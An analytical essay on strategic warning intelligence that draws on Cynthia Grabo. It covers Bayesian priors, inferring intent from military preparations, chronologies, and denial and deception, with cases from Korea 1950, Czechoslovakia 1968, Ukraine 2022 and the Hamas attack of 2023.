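The prior is the hardest number to justify when the event is rare or has never happened. A common method is to choose a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the present one, and see how often the event occurred. But any case belongs to many classes. Suppose X and its neighbours have gone to war in one year out of fifty, but in three of the twelve crises in which one of them massed troops on a border. The broad class gives a prior of 2 per cent a year, and the narrow class 25 per cent for each crisis. The narrow class may resemble the present case more closely, but it rests on only twelve examples. An analyst who uses it must not count the massing of troops again as an indication, because the prior already includes it.

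The length of the forecast period also matters. If the chance of an attack is 5 per cent a year and is spread evenly, the chance for one month is only about 0.4 per cent. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 30 would raise the yearly figure to 61 per cent, but the monthly figure to about 11 per cent.

If an event has no precedent, its absence from the record is still evidence about its probability, though weaker evidence than people tend to assume. Even if the chance of an attack were as high as 14 per cent every year, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of going twenty years without one. The calculation also holds only if conditions have stayed the same, and an analyst may be worried precisely because they have changed. This is a particular problem for unprecedented AI developments.

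Grabo describes a capable supervisor of political intelligence on the Soviet Union who treated precedent as proof. In the mid-1950s he resisted for weeks the judgment that the Soviet Union was preparing to send arms to the Middle East, although the evidence was almost overwhelming. He argued that it had never exported arms outside the communist world and therefore never would. In Bayesian terms, he had set the prior at zero, and no evidence can raise it from there because updating multiplies the prior odds. Analysts who want evidence to change their estimates have to start with a probability above zero, however small.

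Military doctrine can help analysts set a prior where precedent is missing. If an adversary's manuals and exercises provide for a certain kind of surprise attack, an analyst has reason to raise the prior above what the historical record alone would justify. But armies plan for many wars they never fight, so doctrine is better evidence of how an attack would begin than of whether one is coming. It is therefore more useful for estimating likelihood ratios than for setting the prior.

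The table applies the evidence about state X to different priors.

| Prior probability | All three indications independent | Embassy report repeats the traveller's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 1% |
| 1% | 23% | 9% |
| 5% | 61% | 34% |
| 10% | 77% | 53% |
| 20% | 88% | 71% |

The choice between a prior of 1 per cent and one of 10 per cent affects the result here more than the discovery that two reports had the same source. Few analysts could defend one prior over the other with much confidence, so it is more honest to calculate the answer for several priors and report the range. Stronger evidence makes the choice matter less, but with a prior of 0.1 per cent the indications would have to multiply the odds by 999 to raise the probability of an attack to 50 per cent.

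Differences in priors may also explain some of the wide disagreements that Grabo saw among analysts with the same reports. If three analysts agreed that the evidence multiplied the odds by 30, but began with priors of about 7, 2 and 0.6 per cent, they would end near 70, 40 and 15 per cent. They could argue about the reports without finding the reason they disagreed, unless each stated his or her prior.

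## Inferring intentions from capabilities and preparations

Analysts who agree on the size of a military build-up may still disagree about its purpose. According to an old military precept, intelligence officers should estimate an adversary's capabilities (what it is able to do) and not its intentions (what it has decided or is inclined to do). Grabo accepted the precept for commanders in the field but rejected it for national warning. She argued that analysts can often infer intentions from capabilities, because governments rarely pay for a large and unusual build-up unless they expect to use it.

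### Why the precept suits commanders better than governments

A field commander who misjudges the plans of the enemy force in front of him may lose his army, so he is safer if he prepares for whatever that force could do. Grabo thought commanders who failed to do this had lost battles and probably wars.

A government cannot follow the rule so easily, because many foreign states could harm it or its allies and it cannot prepare against all of them at once. It needs to know which are likely to act, and officials expect the intelligence services to tell them. Grabo noted that after a surprise, officials are rarely satisfied to hear that the services had recognised the capability.

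She also pointed out that analysts judge intentions every day, usually without writing the judgment down. For years they may see no need to repeat that China is unlikely to attack the offshore islands in the Taiwan Strait. Such judgments are mostly right, because most countries go on doing what they have been doing. In her experience, analysts invoked the precept when the situation changed and they could no longer say with confidence that nothing would happen, but were unwilling to predict that something would.

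Grabo argued that capabilities, like intentions, are uncertain, whereas people who defend the precept often assume that analysts can measure capabilities accurately and can only guess at intentions. Working out the strength and organisation of a foreign army could take years in peacetime, and during a secret mobilisation the estimates could be far wrong. Analysts usually underestimated the number of ground troops in a build-up, as they did before the North Korean attack of June 1950 and during North Vietnam's mobilisation of 1965–66. Supplies were even harder to count. Many estimates assumed that ammunition and fuel had moved forward with the troops, although an army may be unable to attack without them.

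Analysts also overestimate capabilities. In the 1950s American intelligence considerably overestimated the Soviet missile force. Nobody can count training, leadership or morale, which Grabo thought was another reason estimates of capability could be so wrong. Her rule about underestimates therefore applies to the size of a build-up. An analyst who allows for uncounted troops should not also assume that they will fight well.

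Sometimes an adversary's intentions were easier to establish than what it could accomplish. During the Vietnam War, there was little doubt that North Vietnam meant to send enough supplies through Laos to keep its units in the South fighting, but American analysts found it very difficult to estimate how much arrived. Captured documents and prisoners sometimes revealed the plans for a whole season, but American and allied countermeasures could prevent the North Vietnamese from carrying them out.

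### When preparations are evidence of intention

Grabo wrote that an extraordinary build-up is often "the single most important and valid indication of intent". Her most extreme example is the German High Command facing the Allied forces in Britain in the spring of 1944. She thought it would have been ridiculous for the Germans to say they could see the capability but not judge the intention.

Germany and the Allies were already at war, however. Grabo noticed that analysts who readily drew such conclusions in wartime became reluctant to draw them from similar evidence in peacetime, which she called a psychological hurdle. Part of this reluctance is reasonable, because an attack is fairly probable in wartime even before anyone sees a build-up. The prior probability is lower in peacetime and a build-up has more innocent explanations, so the same evidence justifies less confidence.

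A preparation that places a heavy burden on a country usually has a higher likelihood ratio than one that places a light burden, so it is better evidence that an attack is coming. Any government can issue a threat, but few will take reservists away from their jobs for months without a serious purpose.

Even an expensive preparation is good evidence that a government intends to attack only if a government with some other aim would be unwilling to make it. Suppose state X wants to frighten state Y without attacking it, and knows Y is watching the border. X may well pay for a large deployment that Y can see. It has less reason to stock field hospitals that Y will probably never notice. If Y discovers them, they are therefore better evidence against a bluff than another division on the border would be.

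How easily a government can undo a preparation also affects what analysts can infer from it. Troops sent to a border by train can return the same way, and their arrival is compatible with a threat, an exercise or an attack. Donated blood keeps for only a few weeks, so an army has little reason to move it forward unless it expects casualties soon. Analysts can misjudge which steps are hard to reverse. An army can take back even ammunition it has issued, as the Soviet army did from one regiment in May 1968.

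Grabo thought an attack more probable the further a country departed from its normal military behaviour. A deployment that takes place every autumn has an obvious peacetime explanation, though an adversary may use a familiar exercise as cover. Analysts can recognise unusual behaviour only if someone has recorded what is normal, including how many troops usually come and when they leave.

She also thought a country was more likely to be planning an attack the more its offensive strength exceeded that of the force facing it. If Y keeps three divisions on the border, X does not need fifteen to stop them. The comparison can mislead, because X may be worried about Y's allies or may have overestimated Y's army.

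Analysts cannot use any of this to determine what a build-up means unless they know something about what the government wants. Grabo told analysts to consider a state's objectives, past behaviour and other options as well as its forces. Fifteen divisions are less alarming if X and Y have no quarrel than if X has demanded a province that Y refuses to give up. If X could get the province more easily by other means, an attack is less likely, provided X believes those means would work.

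### Bluffs, conditional threats and settlements

A build-up may be an exercise, in which case the troops should leave when it ends. It may be a defensive reaction, which should ease if the other side withdraws. It may also be a way of forcing concessions, and then analysts have to ask what the government will do if it does not get them. A bluffing government will back down, but another may make the same demands with the same troops and attack if its opponent refuses. The two are hard to distinguish because both want the opponent to see the build-up and would prefer to win without fighting.

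Grabo argued that an analyst who warns of an attack may have judged the adversary's intentions correctly even if the crisis ends in a settlement. Some people had objected that, because the United States never attacked the Soviet missile bases in Cuba in October 1962, nobody could have drawn conclusions about American intentions. She replied that the United States had not needed to attack. The Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles because it judged, correctly in her view, that an attack was likely.

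Her reply is sound, since an intention can be conditional, but it could be used to defend almost any warning. After a settlement, a government that was bluffing and one that was ready to fight may have left the same public record, so an analyst who predicted an attack can claim to have been right in either case. One remedy is to state the condition beforehand. For example, the warning might be that X will probably attack unless Y gives up the province. If Y refuses and X sends its troops home anyway, that counts against the warning.

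### The Chinese intervention in Korea

In the autumn of 1950, American and other United Nations forces drove the North Korean army back across the 38th parallel, which had divided the two Koreas. They then advanced towards the Yalu River, which forms much of North Korea's border with China. Chinese troops were gathering across the river in Manchuria. According to Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*, a chapter from an American military history, more than two-thirds of the first force China sent into Korea had been near the border since July.

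China had also told the Indian ambassador on 3 October that it would enter the war if American and United Nations troops crossed the parallel. The foreign ministry then issued a blunt public warning, and three days later, in mid-October, the first Chinese divisions began secretly crossing the Yalu.

With a hostile army approaching its border, China could reasonably have been moving troops there for defence or to make its threat more believable, rather than to attack. The CIA judged in October that there were "no convincing indications" that China intended to intervene on a full scale. It thought this "not probable in 1950" unless the Soviet Union decided on a global war, partly because the most favourable military moment had passed. On 15 October, the day after Chinese troops had apparently begun crossing into Korea, President Truman met General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United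 Nations forces, on Wake Island. Both men brought assessments that Chinese intervention was unlikely.

American forces met Chinese troops in late October and soon took prisoners and identified the Chinese units. China had clearly intervened, but analysts still had to judge how far it would go. In early November, Chinese and international communist propaganda changed sharply to all-out support for North Korea. The CIA's *Chinese Communist Intervention in Korea* (1950), a national estimate dated 8 November, put Chinese strength in North Korea at 30,000 to 40,000.

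That figure was much too low, and nine Chinese armies took part in the offensive later that month. Grabo thought the deployments to Manchuria were also probably at least double most estimates of the time. These errors affected the judgment of intentions as well. A force of 40,000 might have come to protect the border area or slow the American advance, but nine armies would have been much harder to explain that way.

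By 15 November the inter-agency warning committee had reversed its October view that China was increasingly unlikely to intervene openly. Grabo considered the new judgment a substantial warning that major intervention was likely, though not as clear as it could have been. Nobody could establish afterwards who had read the judgment or how many had believed it. A later CIA study of the agency's reporting lists another estimate on Chinese intervention, dated 24 November.

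Nobody halted the advance towards the Yalu or prepared defences against a major Chinese attack. The main Chinese offensive began on 26 November and nearly ended in disaster for the American and allied forces. Grabo thought a single staff officer could have changed the course of events by convincing MacArthur in time, whatever the agencies in Washington had concluded.

She blamed the near disaster directly on the failure to follow the capabilities precept. MacArthur could have prepared for what the Chinese army was able to do without knowing what China's leaders had decided. But Truman's government also had to choose whether MacArthur's army should continue towards the Yalu. That choice depended on how likely China was to carry out its threat, which the government could not judge from a list of Chinese divisions alone.

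### The warning before Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 without attacking, then began another build-up in the autumn. American officials estimated in December that Russia had deployed 70,000 troops and could increase the number to 175,000. By February 2022 Estonia's foreign intelligence service put the number at more than 150,000 and called the build-up Russia's largest in thirty years. Anyone could see much of the build-up in commercial satellite photographs. Russia denied that it planned a war but invaded on 24 February.

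Some of the evidence that worried American officials was less visible. Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, later described "unusual and sharp increases" in Russian funding for military contingency operations and reserve forces, while other needs, such as the pandemic response, were short of money. Hot Air's *U.S. struggled to convince allies and Zelensky of risk of Ukraine invasion* (2022) quotes her remarks from a Washington Post investigation. The spending is hard to explain as a bluff, because it was costly and could do little to frighten an opponent who did not know about it. American officials also noticed that Russia was moving blood supplies to the border.

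Besides seeing the build-up, the Americans had obtained "extraordinary detail" about Russia's secret plans, according to Haines. In December they still said that President Putin had not made a decision. Shortly before the invasion they received intelligence that Russian commanders had orders to proceed, according to RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, and President Biden said he was "convinced" that Putin had decided on war. Because the Americans had direct evidence of the plans, the case is not a clean test of whether analysts can infer intentions from capabilities.

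British intelligence also expected an invasion, but most other allies were harder to persuade. LRT's *‘Only Brits and Balts were onboard’* (2022) summarises the Washington Post's finding that only Britain and the Baltic states heeded the warnings.

French officials accepted that Russian troops were moving but doubted the conclusion the Americans drew from it. Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues interviewed several of these officials after the invasion for *Blinded by Bias* (2025), a study for The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS). One senior Foreign Ministry official said that French intelligence had seen "exactly the same thing" as the Americans. The French could not independently establish what Russia meant to do with its forces, and the Americans would not say how they knew. Some French officials also remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 and suspected that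 the United States was pushing them towards an aggressive policy.

French officials had several explanations for Russia's build-up other than a planned invasion. Many thought Russia was trying to force Ukraine into concessions under the Minsk agreements, the 2014 and 2015 accords that were supposed to end the fighting in eastern Ukraine. France was one of the mediators, so its officials were used to interpreting Russia's behaviour in that context. They had explained the spring deployment in the same way, and no attack had followed. One senior officer said it was hard to tell whether the troops were on an exercise that might end after a few weeks. When Russia demanded in December that NATO return to its 1997 borders, another officer took this as an opening position for negotiations.

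French officials also thought that Russia had too few troops to take and occupy a country as large as Ukraine. If Putin wanted control of Ukraine, they expected him to use less demanding methods, such as economic pressure or subverting the government from inside. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later said that his services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous cost" and believed that Russia had other options.

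In January 2022, new American and British intelligence showed that Russia had capabilities needed for a large offensive. French opinion of the Russian force changed considerably, and one senior officer recalled expecting it to control all of Ukraine within a few days. According to Sweijs and colleagues, French officials found a full-scale invasion more plausible but still thought it unlikely because it would harm Russia too much. They had lost one of their main reasons for this conclusion but still held it, so it seems to have depended mostly on their belief that Putin would weigh the harm as they did.

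The interviews took place after everyone knew the outcome, and the officials had reason to make their mistakes sound sensible. But their account agrees with Burkhard's. HCSS found in the same study that German officials, like the French, misinterpreted Russia's moves and did not recognise how close the invasion was.

As late as January, Ukraine's President Zelensky described the build-up as psychological pressure. He also feared that talk of war would cause panic and damage the economy, so his public statements may not have fully reflected what he believed. Ukrainian commanders expected the main attack in the Donbas, the eastern region where fighting had continued since 2014. They thought the force north of Kyiv was a diversion and too small to capture the city.

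The Ukrainians were right that Russia's force could not capture Kyiv, and the French were right that the war would be enormously expensive for Russia. Both wrongly assumed that Russia's leaders knew this. Putin appears to have expected little resistance. A government decides whether to attack based on what it believes its army can do, so analysts who infer intentions from capabilities also have to estimate how strong the adversary thinks it is. They may correctly judge that an attack would be foolish and still have little reason to think it will not happen.

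American and British intelligence overestimated the Russian army and underestimated the Ukrainian one. American analysts expected Russia to make substantial gains and thought Kyiv could easily fall. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who directed the Defense Intelligence Agency, later admitted that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment. The mistake may have made the invasion easier to predict, because analysts who believed, as Putin did, that Russia would win quickly had less reason to doubt that he would try.

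Many specialists outside government made the same mistake. In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a report he wrote with the historian Eliot Cohen, O'Brien argues that they grossly overestimated Russian capabilities and predicted a quick and decisive war. He finds their certainty as remarkable as their error. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) objects that wars are inherently hard to predict and that neither O'Brien nor Cohen is a specialist on Russia. If wars are so hard to predict, the wrong forecast is easier to excuse, but the specialists also should have been less certain.

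The misjudgment affected how governments used the warning. O'Brien argues that pessimism about Ukraine's chances limited military aid before the invasion, since weapons would make little difference if the war ended in days. French officials told Sweijs and colleagues that they sent none partly for this reason and partly because they feared giving Putin a pretext. In an opinion article for The Cipher Brief, a former American intelligence officer writes that the most important sanctions and the large increase in weapons came only after Russian troops crossed the border. But the warning led to more action than the one in Korea. Britain sent anti-tank missiles before the invasion, and they proved important in Ukraine's defence.

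## Building a case over months instead of reporting the latest news

An analyst who has read only this week's reports cannot tell whether a troop build-up is unusual. The same troops may have come to the border last spring and gone home, and current intelligence seldom covers events that far back. Grabo demanded exhaustive research, a form of cumulative analysis in which analysts keep rereading old reports alongside new ones.

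### What daily reports leave out

Grabo notes in her monograph that officials get most of their information about a developing crisis from current publications and briefings, so it matters what the writers omit. They may drop an indication because it is weak or old, because it contradicts another, or because there are too many to print. Some items do not make a good story, and others, sometimes the most important, are too highly classified for the publication. For a week in October 1962, writers could not mention in the usual publications that the United States had discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba.

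Each omission may be reasonable on the day. But five independent reports that each double the odds of an attack would together multiply those odds by 32, and an editor who considers each report in a different week might print none of them.

In a crisis, the people who write the daily reports have little time to review the files. Their superiors want more briefings and estimates while incoming material piles up, so the writers have to rely on memory for what arrived last month. The night duty officer may have read newer reports than anyone else, but has probably never seen many of the older ones.

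Daily reporting can still have a good record in quiet times, largely regardless of its quality. Grabo estimated that things are fairly normal about 95 per cent of the time, so somebody who received no information and reported every day that nothing unusual was happening would usually be right. Because of that record, readers may trust a daily publication to notice when something changes.

Grabo wanted analysts to keep up with new information, since even short delays had contributed to wrong conclusions. Reporting the latest news and building a long-term case also overlap, and *Watchman for All Seasons* points out that one analyst is often expected to do both. Grabo argued for separate warning specialists mainly because they would have time for the old files.

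### Keeping a chronology

Grabo told warning analysts to keep any unexplained report until they were reasonably sure it was wrong or had found a satisfactory innocent explanation. Her preferred tool was a chronology, a list of possible indications in the order the events happened. It should include rumours and doubtful reports, marked as such, and cover political as well as military events. It should also include what the analyst's own government has done, because the adversary may be reacting to it. Analysts can list two items without first proving that they are connected.

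Reports often arrive out of order, so analysts need to record when each event happened. Suppose an analyst hears in June that state X closed a border road in the second week of March, and in July that it called up army doctors that same week. If the office files reports by date of arrival, the two will be a month apart, and different specialists may be handling them. A chronology puts them side by side, and the analyst can ask whether X's leaders made a decision just before that week. Grabo found that a country making serious military preparations had often begun several of them at about the same time.

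A new report can also change the meaning of an old one. Suppose the analyst learned in March that a company in X had rented warehouses near the border. Companies do this for many commercial reasons, so the report had a likelihood ratio of about 1. In June a photograph shows army fuel trucks unloading at the same warehouses. The March report now suggests that the army had begun preparing to store fuel by March. The analyst should judge the two reports together, because multiplying their separate likelihood ratios could count the same fuel store twice.

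Grabo argued that the larger and riskier the operation a government is planning, the more parts of national life it will disturb, so analysts should be more willing than usual to treat odd events in unrelated fields as connected. She also wrote that while "not all anomalies lead to crises, all crises are made up of anomalies".

She conceded that few offices kept proper chronologies, probably because they took so much work. But old files could suddenly become valuable. For ten years few people asked for studies of how the Soviet Union had reacted to the Hungarian revolt of 1956, until demand picked up in the summer of 1968.

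### Why reports may become fewer before an attack

In *Strategic Warning*, an article on timing, Grabo argued that the evidence often thins out as an attack approaches, because the most visible preparations come early. Once they are over, a daily publication has fewer new items to print, and its readers and writers may come to believe that the danger is passing. Grabo was replying to the view, held by many officials, that the evidence would become clearer closer to an attack. In 1966, American estimators judged that the intelligence services were unlikely to warn of a probable Soviet attack until a few hours beforehand, if at all.

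A quiet week is usually weak evidence of this. Suppose X has completed its build-up and an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 50 per cent. A week then passes without new troop movements. If the analyst thinks such a week is 80 per cent likely when X is planning an attack and 95 per cent likely when it is not, the probability falls only to about 46 per cent. The analyst also knows that the troops are still in the field. If that is 95 per cent likely when X is planning an attack and 50 per cent likely when it is not, and the two observations are independent, the probability rises to about 62 per cent. A daily report might mention neither observation, because neither is a new event.

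Grabo's best example of the problem comes from northern Laos, where North Vietnamese troops began moving towards the Plain of Jars in the autumn of 1969, earlier in the season than usual. From the first week of October the Watch Committee's weekly report forecast a major offensive. The committee dropped the forecast after eight weeks because readers had begun to question it and the warning was losing its effect, although members did not think the forecast was wrong. They renewed it in mid-January, when there were signs that the preparations were intensifying. The offensive began in mid-February, four months after the first warning.

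Two years later, again in October, analysts saw a similar build-up involving the same division. This time they forecast major attacks but mostly avoided calling them imminent. The North Vietnamese attacked in mid-December with almost no tactical warning and drove the government's forces from the plain within days.

Grabo concluded from such cases that warning is not a forecast of imminence. She thought analysts could probably judge correctly whether an adversary was preparing to attack. They could be less confident about whether its preparations were complete, and even less confident about when they would be. She considered predictions of the date of attack the least reliable.

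Analysts can sometimes predict timing as well as probability. According to The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, American intelligence identified both the likely Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the period in which it would come, though it had unusually detailed knowledge of Russia's plans. A warning that gives a probability but no timing is also harder to use. An official who put troops on full alert in October 1969 would have had to keep them there for four months, or stand them down while the danger was still growing.

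### Czechoslovakia in 1968

In January 1968 Alexander Dubček became leader of the Czechoslovak Communist Party. His government allowed much freer speech and planned real elections, and there was talk of legalising non-communist parties. Dubček promised to remain in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, but Soviet leaders feared that the party was losing its monopoly of power.

CIA's *Czechoslovakia* (1970), a memorandum written after the invasion, follows the Soviet attempts to stop Dubček. In late March the Soviet Union and its allies cautioned the Czechoslovak leaders at a meeting in Dresden. By the end of April the Soviets had worked out ways to station troops in the country without openly invading it. In early May they seem to have hoped that conservatives would take over in Prague, but their pressure only made Dubček more popular. In mid-July they made the dispute public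 in the "Warsaw Letter". At the end of the month they met the Czechoslovak leaders at Čierna, a border town, and tried to intimidate or divide them.

Military preparations accompanied the political pressure. Some of the units that later invaded had been at the border since early May, when the CIA interpreted Soviet movements in Poland as sabre-rattling. In June Warsaw Pact forces held a command exercise inside Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union then recalled reservists, took over civilian transport and mobilised forces from Latvia to Ukraine for a supply exercise that began on 23 July.

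The chronology below combines dates from Grabo's article, the 1970 memorandum and CIA's *Lessons Learned from the 1968 Soviet Invasion of Czechoslovakia*, which draws on an essay by agency historian Donald Steury. The chronology is much clearer than anything an analyst had that summer because it leaves out the hundreds of reports that turned out not to matter.

| 1968 | Military events | Political events |
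|---|---|---|
| 26 July | Five Polish divisions are at high readiness; parts of three East German divisions move into restricted areas south of Berlin | The Polish government is under pressure to prepare for an invasion |
| End of July | Most Soviet troops leave Czechoslovakia but stay near the border; their route signs remain in place | The Čierna talks take place; Dubček's family reportedly leaves for Yugoslavia |
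| Early August | The main invasion forces are largely in position | Warsaw Pact leaders meet at Bratislava and issue a mild statement of solidarity |
| First half of August | More Soviet forces move into Poland | Prague fails to satisfy the Soviet demands |
| 10–11 August | The supply exercise officially ends; an air-defence exercise begins | Soviet leaders are on holiday |
| 18 August | Soviet military radio traffic goes silent across Central Europe | The Soviet leadership holds an emergency meeting in Moscow |
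| 20–21 August | The invasion begins shortly before midnight | |

Grabo called the supply exercise a cover story for mobilising the invasion force and moving it forward. In the monograph Grabo observes that simple deceptions, such as calling a deployment an exercise or offering to negotiate just before an attack, may be enough to calm suspicion. Analysts did not entirely believe the cover story, and the CIA warned that the exercises could be signs of intervention. Most American analysts still expected the Soviet Union to show restraint. The talks at Čierna may have misled them too, but the 1970 memorandum treats the talks as a real attempt to get results without an invasion.

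The agencies had a great deal of good information, but Grabo writes that several items extremely relevant to Soviet intentions apparently never reached senior intelligence officials, let alone policy-makers. There was too much material to report in full, and the people who selected it left out some critical indications. Grabo thought errors of judgment were probably a more important cause of the surprise than these omissions. An American satellite had also photographed crowded airfields and Soviet vehicles marked with white crosses to distinguish them from identical Czechoslovak ones, but nobody recovered the film until after the invasion.

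On 17 July the CIA's Office of National Estimates told Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, that the Soviets might choose to intervene but that it could not foresee what would make them do so. On 3 August the agency's military analysts judged that the Soviet high command had completed preparations sufficient for an intervention "if that is deemed necessary by the political leadership". The Bratislava meeting then seemed to settle the crisis. According to Grabo, analysts almost immediately began to put less stress on the Soviet ability to invade, even though that ability was increasing.

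On the morning of 20 August, Helms and two senior colleagues discussed a news agency report that the Soviet leaders had been called to Moscow. The report and the military alert persuaded them that something was about to happen, most probably an invasion. Helms told President Johnson that day. Johnson replied that the meeting was about the United States, because the two governments were due to announce arms talks on 21 August. Helms had not known about the planned announcement. That night about 250,000 troops began to enter Czechoslovakia.

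In his overview, the CIA historian Steury argues that plenty of accurate strategic warning arrived all summer, that nobody ever withdrew it, and that Johnson could hardly have received more. Grabo's article argues that the agencies reported a capability and put off judging whether the Soviet Union would use it, apparently hoping for clearer evidence at the last moment. Grabo has the stronger argument if strategic warning means a judgment that an attack is probable. Officials learned from the statement of 3 August that the army was ready, but they had to guess how likely its leaders were to send it in.

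Steury can reply that the Soviet leaders had not yet decided. CIA analysts concluded just after the invasion that the decision had come very late, when the balance between factions in Moscow shifted. Western writers long accepted some version of this explanation. In *Nové zdroje o sovietskom rozhodovacom procese v priebehu československej krízy 1968*, Williams (1998) used newly available archives to argue that the Soviet leadership was fairly united and had become convinced that Dubček and his colleagues were deceiving it.

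Even if Moscow decided late to invade, analysts could have warned in the first days of August that an invasion was probable unless Prague met the Soviet demands. If Williams is right, watching whether Dubček kept the promises the Soviets thought he had made would after that have been more useful than looking for factions in Moscow.

### The Hamas attack of October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, broke through the Israeli border fence in many places. Its fighters and others who crossed with them killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in *The New York Times* that November that Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas attack plan more than a year earlier. The plan, a document of about 40 pages that the Israelis code-named "Jericho Wall", gave no date but described a rocket barrage, drones to disable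 cameras and automated guns along the border, and gunmen crossing on paragliders, motorcycles and foot.

The plan circulated widely among military and intelligence leaders, who concluded that Hamas could not carry out an attack on that scale. Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, acknowledged in a summary of its own inquiry, published in March 2025, that it had received versions of the plan in 2018 and 2022 and had not treated it as a threat to prepare for.

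In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, warned that Hamas had held a day-long exercise that closely resembled the plan. According to Bergman and Goldman, who had seen the emails, a colonel responsible for Gaza praised her work but thought the scenario was imaginary and recommended waiting. She disagreed, and reminded her colleagues of the surprise attack on Israel in 1973. No one in the emails predicted an imminent attack.

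The analyst had used a new event to reassess an old document, as Grabo recommended. Her colleagues had dismissed the plan because they thought Hamas was not capable of it. The exercise showed that Hamas was working to become capable, which was a good reason to reopen the earlier judgment. It did not prove that Hamas would attack, since armed groups rehearse many operations they never carry out.

Overnight on 6–7 October, Israeli intelligence noticed that Hamas members were activating Israeli SIM cards. They had done so before without attacking, and officials did not put the border forces on full alert. An official who considered the SIM cards together with the plan and the July exercise would have had more reason for alarm than one who knew only that earlier activations had not led to an attack.

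### What a long file can get wrong

The Israeli officials who dismissed the plan also had years of evidence for their view. The army's inquiry, published in February 2025, found that intelligence officers had long believed that Hamas was deterred and did not want a major war. Hamas seemed to confirm this when it stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and another Gaza group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in August 2022 and May 2023. Once analysts have filed hundreds of reports under one explanation, a single report that contradicts it can look like an error. A newcomer who has not read those reports may see the danger sooner.

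Cumulative analysis also helps less when a crisis develops quickly. Grabo accepted that in a sudden event such as the Hungarian revolt of 1956, warning analysis and current analysis were more or less the same work.

A more general objection is that anyone who stores enough odd reports will eventually find a pattern in them. Critics complained that chronologies connected events merely because they had happened at the same time. Grabo admitted this was fair if an analyst had included everything. She answered that, after a crisis, people nearly always found that more of the information had been relevant than they had realised. But we would expect this if people looked back only at crises. Suppose an office records about 25 unexplained events in an ordinary month. Somebody who knows that an attack followed one such month will probably find five or six events that seem to lead up to it.

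To find out whether chronologies help, researchers would have to compile them for quiet months as well and see whether analysts who did not know the outcome could tell the quiet months from the others. Grabo's defence does not include such a comparison. An analyst can still guard against hindsight by writing down the most likely innocent explanation for each odd event when it is first reported, and what should happen next if that explanation is right. In 1968 the innocent explanation for the Soviet mobilisation was a supply exercise. When the exercise officially ended on 10 August, the troops should have started going home, but more were moving into Poland.

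## Deception, secrecy and missing evidence

An analyst can test an innocent explanation against later events, but the adversary may have invented it, as the Soviet Union did in 1968 when it called a mobilisation a supply exercise. The adversary may also hide the evidence that would disprove the explanation. When expected evidence does not appear, the analyst has to judge whether the adversary is hiding it or it does not exist.

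### Denial and deception

Denial is hiding true information from an opponent, and deception is feeding the opponent false information. Godson and Wirtz (2000), in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, describe them as distinct activities that states combine, because the truth must stay hidden for the opponent to believe a false story. The deceiver also needs channels to carry the story to the opponent and a way to learn whether the opponent believes it. A diplomat or a travelling academic makes a convincing channel, because he may report planted information as his own discovery.

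In *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980) distinguish deception that increases ambiguity from deception that misleads. A deceiver increases ambiguity by making so many possibilities plausible that the opponent cannot tell which to prepare for, and misleads by making one wrong possibility convincing.

The Allies did both before they landed in Normandy in June 1944. Under the Bodyguard plan, they simulated threats to Scandinavia, other parts of France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean, which helped keep German forces in Norway and the Balkans when Germany needed them in France. Under another plan, Fortitude South, they simulated an army in south-east England so that the Germans would expect the main landing at the Pas de Calais. Powerful German forces were still waiting there six weeks after the Normandy landing.

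A confused opponent will probably wait for more information, which gives the attacker time, while a misled opponent sees no reason to wait. The US Army manual quoted in FAS's *military deception* lists delayed decisions and scattered forces among the effects of a confusing deception. Daniel and colleagues add that an attempt to mislead often ends in confusion when the target hesitates, so a deceiver can gain something even if the target never fully believes the story.

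### Grabo's five methods

Grabo sorts the methods of achieving surprise into roughly five groups.

- Security means concealing preparations. Strictly speaking, she does not count it as deception, and it works best for small operations. The communist side largely hid the deployments for closing the Berlin sector border, but nobody could have hidden those for invading Czechoslovakia.
- Political deception includes false statements, insincere offers to negotiate and sudden friendliness. North Korea issued peace proposals for about two weeks before it attacked in June 1950. In 1945 Soviet officials became almost cordial to the Japanese ambassador in Moscow while their army prepared to attack Manchuria.
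- A cover story gives an innocent reason for preparations that are too large to hide. The usual one is that the troops are on manoeuvres.
- Active military deception includes dummy equipment, false radio traffic, planted orders, feints and agents who pretend to defect.
- Confusion and disinformation bury the reliable reports under unreliable ones. A mass of spurious reports did this before China intervened in Korea in 1950, although Grabo thought most of them came from "paper mills", which fabricated intelligence, and not from the Chinese.

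Many active deception tricks are useless to a state that wants to hide that it is going to war at all, because fake preparations would only arouse suspicion. Such a state relies more on diplomacy and cover stories. Grabo thought these should be the least difficult to see through during a massive build-up, because the adversary's friendly words do not match what its army is doing.

She was much less hopeful about the details of an attack. Whaley had concluded from his historical cases that deceivers almost always succeed, even against opponents who are skilled deceivers themselves, and that the same few tricks keep working. His finding may partly reflect which cases historians notice, since a ruse that nobody reacted to leaves little to study. Many American deceptions in the Pacific during the Second World War failed because Japan lacked the reconnaissance to see them, according to *Deception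 In The 21st Century*. Daniel and colleagues point out that people often call a deception successful because the target believed it, without asking whether the target's response helped the deceiver.

### Why governments cannot wait for decisive evidence

On 5 November 1941 the Japanese Navy issued a war plan that accurately described the coming attacks on the Philippines and South-East Asia, but it gave its orders for Pearl Harbor only by word of mouth. A spy who stole the plan would have had a genuine document with the most important fact missing. In 1956 the British government did not tell its own military staff about its arrangement with France and Israel to attack Egypt, so a captured staff officer could not have revealed it.

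These cases are a reason to warn before there is proof. A competent attacker takes the most care to hide the evidence that would prove an attack is coming. A government that waits for that evidence before acting will act against careless adversaries but not careful ones. Adversaries who know this have good reason to put more effort into concealment.

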